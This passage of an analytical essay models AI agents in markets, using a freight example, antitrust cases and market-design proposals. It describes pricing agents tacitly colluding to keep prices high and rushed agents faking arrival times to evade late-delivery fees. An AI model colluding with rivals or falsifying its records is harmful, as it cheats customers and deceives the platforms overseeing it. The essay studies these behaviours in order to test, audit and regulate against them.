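Each carrier replaces its agent about every 90 days. If any replacement ends the arrangement, it survives another day with probability $(89/90)^3$, or 0.967. That is easily high enough for the threat to deter a price cut, even if the rivals took 12 days to notice it. The repeated-game model therefore fits, but it shows only that a price of 1,000 is possible, since 800 is also an equilibrium.

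This model would no longer fit if carriers replaced their agents every week and passed on no records, because the chance that all three agents last another day would then be only 63 percent. It would also be the wrong model if the agents turned out to be simple learners that do not represent their rivals' strategies. Banchio and Mantegazza found that such agents can keep prices high without any threat, so a model based on deterrence would give the wrong cause for the high prices.

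Now suppose 3,000 carriers sell through one platform, which sets a single price that balances supply and demand. Each carries 100 loads a day, the price is 900, and a load still costs 800. If one agent holds back half its loads, total supply falls by one part in 6,000. Suppose a 1 percent cut in supply raises the price by 2 percent. The agent then gains 0.30 on each of its remaining 50 loads, or 15, and loses the 5,000 profit it would have made on the other 50. It should take the price as given, and no rival will notice what it does.

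In this market, the mix of agents changes. Suppose careful agents deliver 2 percent of loads late, while rushed agents save 20 per load by leaving no slack in the schedule, but deliver 12 percent late. Shippers can't tell them apart when they book. A careful agent earns 100 per load and a rushed one 120. If carriers copy agents each month in proportion to profit, the ratio of rushed to careful agents grows by a factor of 1.2 a month, without any agent having to anticipate anything. Rushed agents then go from 1 percent to half the market in just over two years.

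The total number of agents can be misleading, however, because 3,000 carriers split among 1,000 separate routes, three to a route, would be playing 1,000 small repeated games. The analyst should also switch models if one developer's AI model sets supply for many carriers. If that developer controls 40 percent of supply and holds back a tenth of its clients' loads, the price rises by 72 and each client's daily profit goes from 10,000 to 15,480. Carriers that use other AI models earn 17,200, so clients have a reason to leave, as they did in Shaki and colleagues' meta-game. If rivals don't respond, holding back loads is profitable only for a developer with more than about 5.6 percent of supply.

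Both models can apply to the same market on different timescales. On the route with three carriers, a version of the agent that charges 1,000 alongside its rivals earns 1.8 million in 90 days, while one that undercuts them earns 57,000 and then nothing. A carrier that keeps its more profitable versions will end up with agents that hold prices high, even if nobody at the firm considered collusion.

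### What each model predicts for the same change

A platform or regulator that wants to improve such markets has several obvious options, and the two kinds of model often disagree about them.

| Change | Repeated-game model | Selection model |
|---|---|---|
| **More competitors** | High prices are harder to sustain, and so is honesty that depends on repeat business | Thinner margins make cost-cutting traits spread faster |
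| **More transparency** | Others can punish cheating, but also price cuts | Buyers can reward quality and reject agents that mainly promote their own copies |
| **Longer memory** | Threats and reputations become more effective | Old lessons protect good conduct, but bad habits also last longer |
| **Persistent identities** | Cheats can't start afresh, but rivals can coordinate more easily | Buyers can judge a whole lineage if its copies share an identifier |
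| **More varied models** | Collusion is harder, and developers have less reason to make agents cooperate | One shock destroys fewer agents, but harmful variants appear sooner |
| **Heavier penalties** | Deterrence improves up to a point, but false alarms cost more | Offenders die out, but agents that fake compliance may replace them |

More competitors would lower prices on the freight route. With ten carriers, undercutting is unprofitable only if $\delta$ is at least 0.895. The chance that all ten agents last another day is 0.894, so the arrangement narrowly fails. On the large platform, if competition cuts a careful agent's margin from 100 to 50, a rushed agent earns 70, or 1.4 times as much, and rushed agents reach half the market in about 14 months instead of 25. Shippers would pay less, but late deliveries would become common sooner. More competition is therefore safest where customers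 can check what they are buying.

The results on transparency conflict more sharply, but they concern different information. In Ely and Szentes's economy, buyers needed to know what the machines did, and only perfect transparency stopped machines that used too much of their output to make copies. In the pricing experiment by Bichler and colleagues, the sellers were language-model agents, and prices were much higher when they could see and use each other's current prices. A freight platform can therefore show shippers each carrier's delivery record and hide each carrier's quotes from its rivals. This works less well on a route with three carriers, because a carrier whose bookings fall from 100 to zero knows that a rival undercut it.

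Persistent identities create a similar problem. Shippers need them to avoid unreliable carriers, but Arslan and colleagues found that keeping the same partners raised prices among learning agents. A platform could let shippers identify carriers while showing carriers only a market price. For market selection to work, the identifier should also track an agent's lineage, because banning one account does little if a thousand others run the same configuration.

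Penalties are harder to set because their effect depends on what agents can hide. Suppose the large platform charges carriers 250 for each late delivery, and some rushed agents spend 15 per load on faking arrival times. Profits per load are then as follows:

| Agent | No late fee | Late fee of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 100 | 95 |
| **Rushed** | 120 | 90 |
| **Rushed, fakes arrival times** | 105 | 105 |

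Any fee above 200 makes careful agents more profitable than openly rushed ones, but no fee makes them more profitable than the fakers. Raising it further only lowers careful agents' profits, because they occasionally deliver late. Audits can solve the problem. If the platform accurately checks 5 percent of arrivals and charges 1,700 for each fake it finds, faking costs about 10 per load on average, just enough to make careful agents the most profitable. The penalty can be heavy as long as it applies to something the platform can verify.

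More varied models have the clearest advantage when one developer controls a large share of supply. If ten developers each had 4 percent of the freight market, none would gain by holding back loads on its own. But Keppo and colleagues found that differences in goals and information lowered prices much more than differences in model size, so requiring carriers to use different brands of model might achieve little.

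### What developers should test and set

A developer who tests one agent against a fixed set of tasks will miss most of these effects. To test behavior with repeat partners, the developer should keep the same rival for hundreds of rounds without revealing which round is last, then force the rival to cut its price once. On the freight route, if prices move in steps of 10, the most profitable reply to a rival's price of 990 is 980, so an agent that charges 980 may only be competing. An agent that drops to 800 gives up all profit that day, which looks much more like punishment. The developer should then repeat the test with a new rival to see whether the behavior depends on a shared history.

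When a developer tests an agent against copies of itself, the proportion of copies should match the market share the developer expects, since the effects of a common instruction grow with that share. The tests should also measure how often copies fail together, which a test of a single copy can't show. If each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, at least one copy fails 63 percent of the time, but the rest can usually take over its work. If the copies always fail together, all 100 fail 1 percent of the time, leaving none to take over.

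A developer can test across generations by repeating the comparison from the arithmetic market under the payment rule that customers will use. The developer would copy the most profitable agents in one population and random agents in another. The tests should measure qualities that the payment rule ignores, such as lateness in the freight market. A short pilot could easily miss the problem, because rushed agents would have grown only from 1 to 3 percent of the market after six months of selection.

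Memory is probably the most important setting, and what an agent should remember depends on whom the memory is about. A carrier's agent needs to remember which shippers paid and which subcontractors turned up. It has less need of a daily record of each rival's prices, and replacing such records with summaries lowered prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues. But simple learners can keep prices high without any record, so the developer has to test the agent with the memory it will have when deployed.

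Disclosure should also depend on the audience. Customers benefit from seeing an agent's record and knowing which agents share a lineage. Showing them a model's brand is less useful. In Liu and colleagues' market, trade between different models collapsed when brands were shown, and overall results did not improve. Publishing an agent's pricing rule is riskier still, because rivals could use it to predict how the agent would respond to a price cut.

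### What deployed agents should do

An agent can use the same arithmetic to decide how far to trust a partner. A carrier might gain 150 by dropping a booked load for a better-paying one, but lose 100 in profit on each later load it misses out on as a result. It has reason to keep the booking only if it expects that dropping it would lose at least 1.5 later loads, from that shipper or from others who hear about it. If the shipper's agent expects the carrier to lose fewer loads than that, it should ask for a deposit or pay only on delivery.

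The agent should usually reciprocate with partners that pass this test, and it should allow for mistakes. A truck may be late because of an accident, so a short pause in bookings is usually better than a permanent ban. Reciprocating has no such benefit in a large anonymous market, where an agent should take the price as given and compare it with its own costs. It should still keep its promises even when nobody would notice a breach, but its developer has to build that in, since the market won't reward it.

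Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the arrangement. Suppose two carriers fill each other's empty return trips and each saves 150 per trip. The gain comes from less wasted driving, and shippers may get lower prices. If three carriers instead keep prices at 1,000, they gain 60,000 a day over pricing at cost, and shippers pay that much more. Both arrangements can rely on recognition, memory and retaliation, so an agent has to tell them apart by asking who pays for the gain. A reasonable default would be to reciprocate with customers and suppliers, never coordinate prices or output with rivals, and refer other joint projects with rivals to a person.

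### Competition law on pricing algorithms

Whether a price is legal depends mainly on how firms came to charge it, and less on how high it is. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, requires an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement, because competitors may independently make the same decision. Plaintiffs without direct evidence need additional facts, such as a motive to conspire or actions that went against a firm's own interests. Three freight agents that separately learned to charge 1,000 might therefore be acting lawfully, although shippers would pay as much as they would to a cartel.

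Firms run a greater risk when they share a supplier. A hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires a supplier (the hub), its customers (the spokes), and an agreement among those customers (the rim). Hotel guests accused several Atlantic City casino-hotels of such a conspiracy. They alleged that the hotels sent current, nonpublic prices and occupancy data to Cendyn's software, which combined the data to recommend room rates, and that Cendyn's clients charged the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no rim. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026, so the case can continue, but the allegations remain unproven.

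Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first time a federal appeals court had let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. But the court said its analysis "might change" if the supplier had shared confidential data among its customers, according to Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that these cases depend on whether the software pools rivals' nonpublic data.

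The US government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, also focuses on data. Under the terms described in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. It can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. WSOC-TV reported that a North Carolina judge approved the settlement in May 2026.

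These rules make it harder for landlords to monitor one another through a shared supplier, but the software can still use public data. The agents that Bichler and colleagues studied needed only past prices, so a ban on pooling confidential data wouldn't affect similar agents in markets where past prices are public.

The Justice Department is also considering language models as possible hubs. In the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads its criminal antitrust enforcement, described two competitors that feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations. In Glad's view, the antitrust question begins if each firm understood that its data would shape the prices recommended to the other. Glad also argued that a firm's intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, even if an autonomous agent does the coordinating, and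 said that "the model did it" is not compliance. It is less clear how this applies to the carrier that keeps its most profitable versions without asking why they earn more, since doing so is not obviously an agreement.

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices or commercial terms, including output and availability. The definition isn't limited to confidential data, so it could cover a language model that reads rivals' posted prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces another person to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to bring a case by no longer requiring a complaint to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic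 Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether this easier standard applies in federal court. Courts may also block parts of other state laws. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent setting.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes the 2016 Eturas case, in which a booking platform automatically capped the discounts that Lithuanian travel agencies could offer. The EU's highest court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement. A carrier could be in a similar position if it learned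 that its freight platform was enforcing a minimum price.

Article 101 is harder to apply when algorithms learn to coordinate by themselves, a problem that Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, calls the "Digital Eye" scenario. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on corporate accountability under Article 101, contrasts this scenario with predictable algorithms, whose conduct can legally be attributed to the firm. It proposes that firms should have to design their algorithms to comply with competition law and correct any anticompetitive results that still appear. The second duty would apply to a carrier that did not investigate why its agents were so profitable.

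Critics worry that broad rules would punish ordinary software use. In comments on possible new US guidelines for collaboration among competitors, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that liability should require evidence of coordination, not merely parallel use of software. This argument has some merit, since two firms may charge the same price simply because they have the same costs. But if courts look only for communication or shared data, they will miss agents that coordinate by watching public prices. Regulators could get better evidence if they could require firms to run the forced price cut test that developers can use.

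### Designed markets for agents

Platforms can also try to prevent these problems by designing markets specifically for agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They are especially concerned with permeability, meaning how easily events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in stock prices. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might stop a similar crash in the sandbox from spreading to the human economy.

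Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose two freight agents have 100 credits each. One buys a morning loading slot for 70, and the other buys an evening slot for 20. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if neither user would rather have the other's slot and remaining credits. Rich users can't use their wealth to outbid poor ones. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly and use what it buys more efficiently, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent.

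Equal budgets don't prevent collusion in repeated auctions. Three carriers' agents could take turns winning the morning slot with a bid of 1 credit, then use the credits they saved to outbid a fourth carrier in other auctions. The platform could make this harder by hiding who won, but then losing bidders couldn't check that the auction was fair.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make other market designs practical. One is deferred acceptance, which matches two sides of a market using their ranked preferences. In the freight market, each shipper's agent would apply to the shipper's favorite carrier. Carriers would provisionally keep the applications they liked best and reject the rest, and rejected agents would apply to their next choice until no applications were left to make. No shipper and carrier would then both prefer each other to their assigned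 partners, and if the market ran only once, a shipper couldn't gain by misreporting its preferences. People find it tedious to rank hundreds of options, but agents could do it easily. The design would remove one reason for strategic behavior, since shippers' agents wouldn't need to predict one another. Repetition could bring strategic behavior back, because agents that meet every day can reward each other for misreporting.

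Cheap agents also create congestion. If each shipper's agent requests quotes from all 3,000 carriers for every load, the carriers must answer far more requests than they can win. Shahidi and colleagues suggest charging for such actions, as the network company Cloudflare lets websites charge agents for crawling their pages. They also discuss digital IDs and proof-of-personhood systems, which would stop one person from posing as many and could keep a cheating carrier from rejoining under a new name. But these systems identify the person behind an agent, not the agent's lineage, so 3,000 honest, verified carriers could still run copies of the same rushed agent.

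Who supplies the agents also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends them. A platform's own agents may have better data, but they can steer users toward options that benefit the platform. If most carriers and shippers borrowed agents from the same freight platform, that platform would be the large provider in Shaki and colleagues' meta-game, with clients on both sides of many bookings. It could stop them from cheating each other, but it could also keep freight prices high and take a commission on every load.
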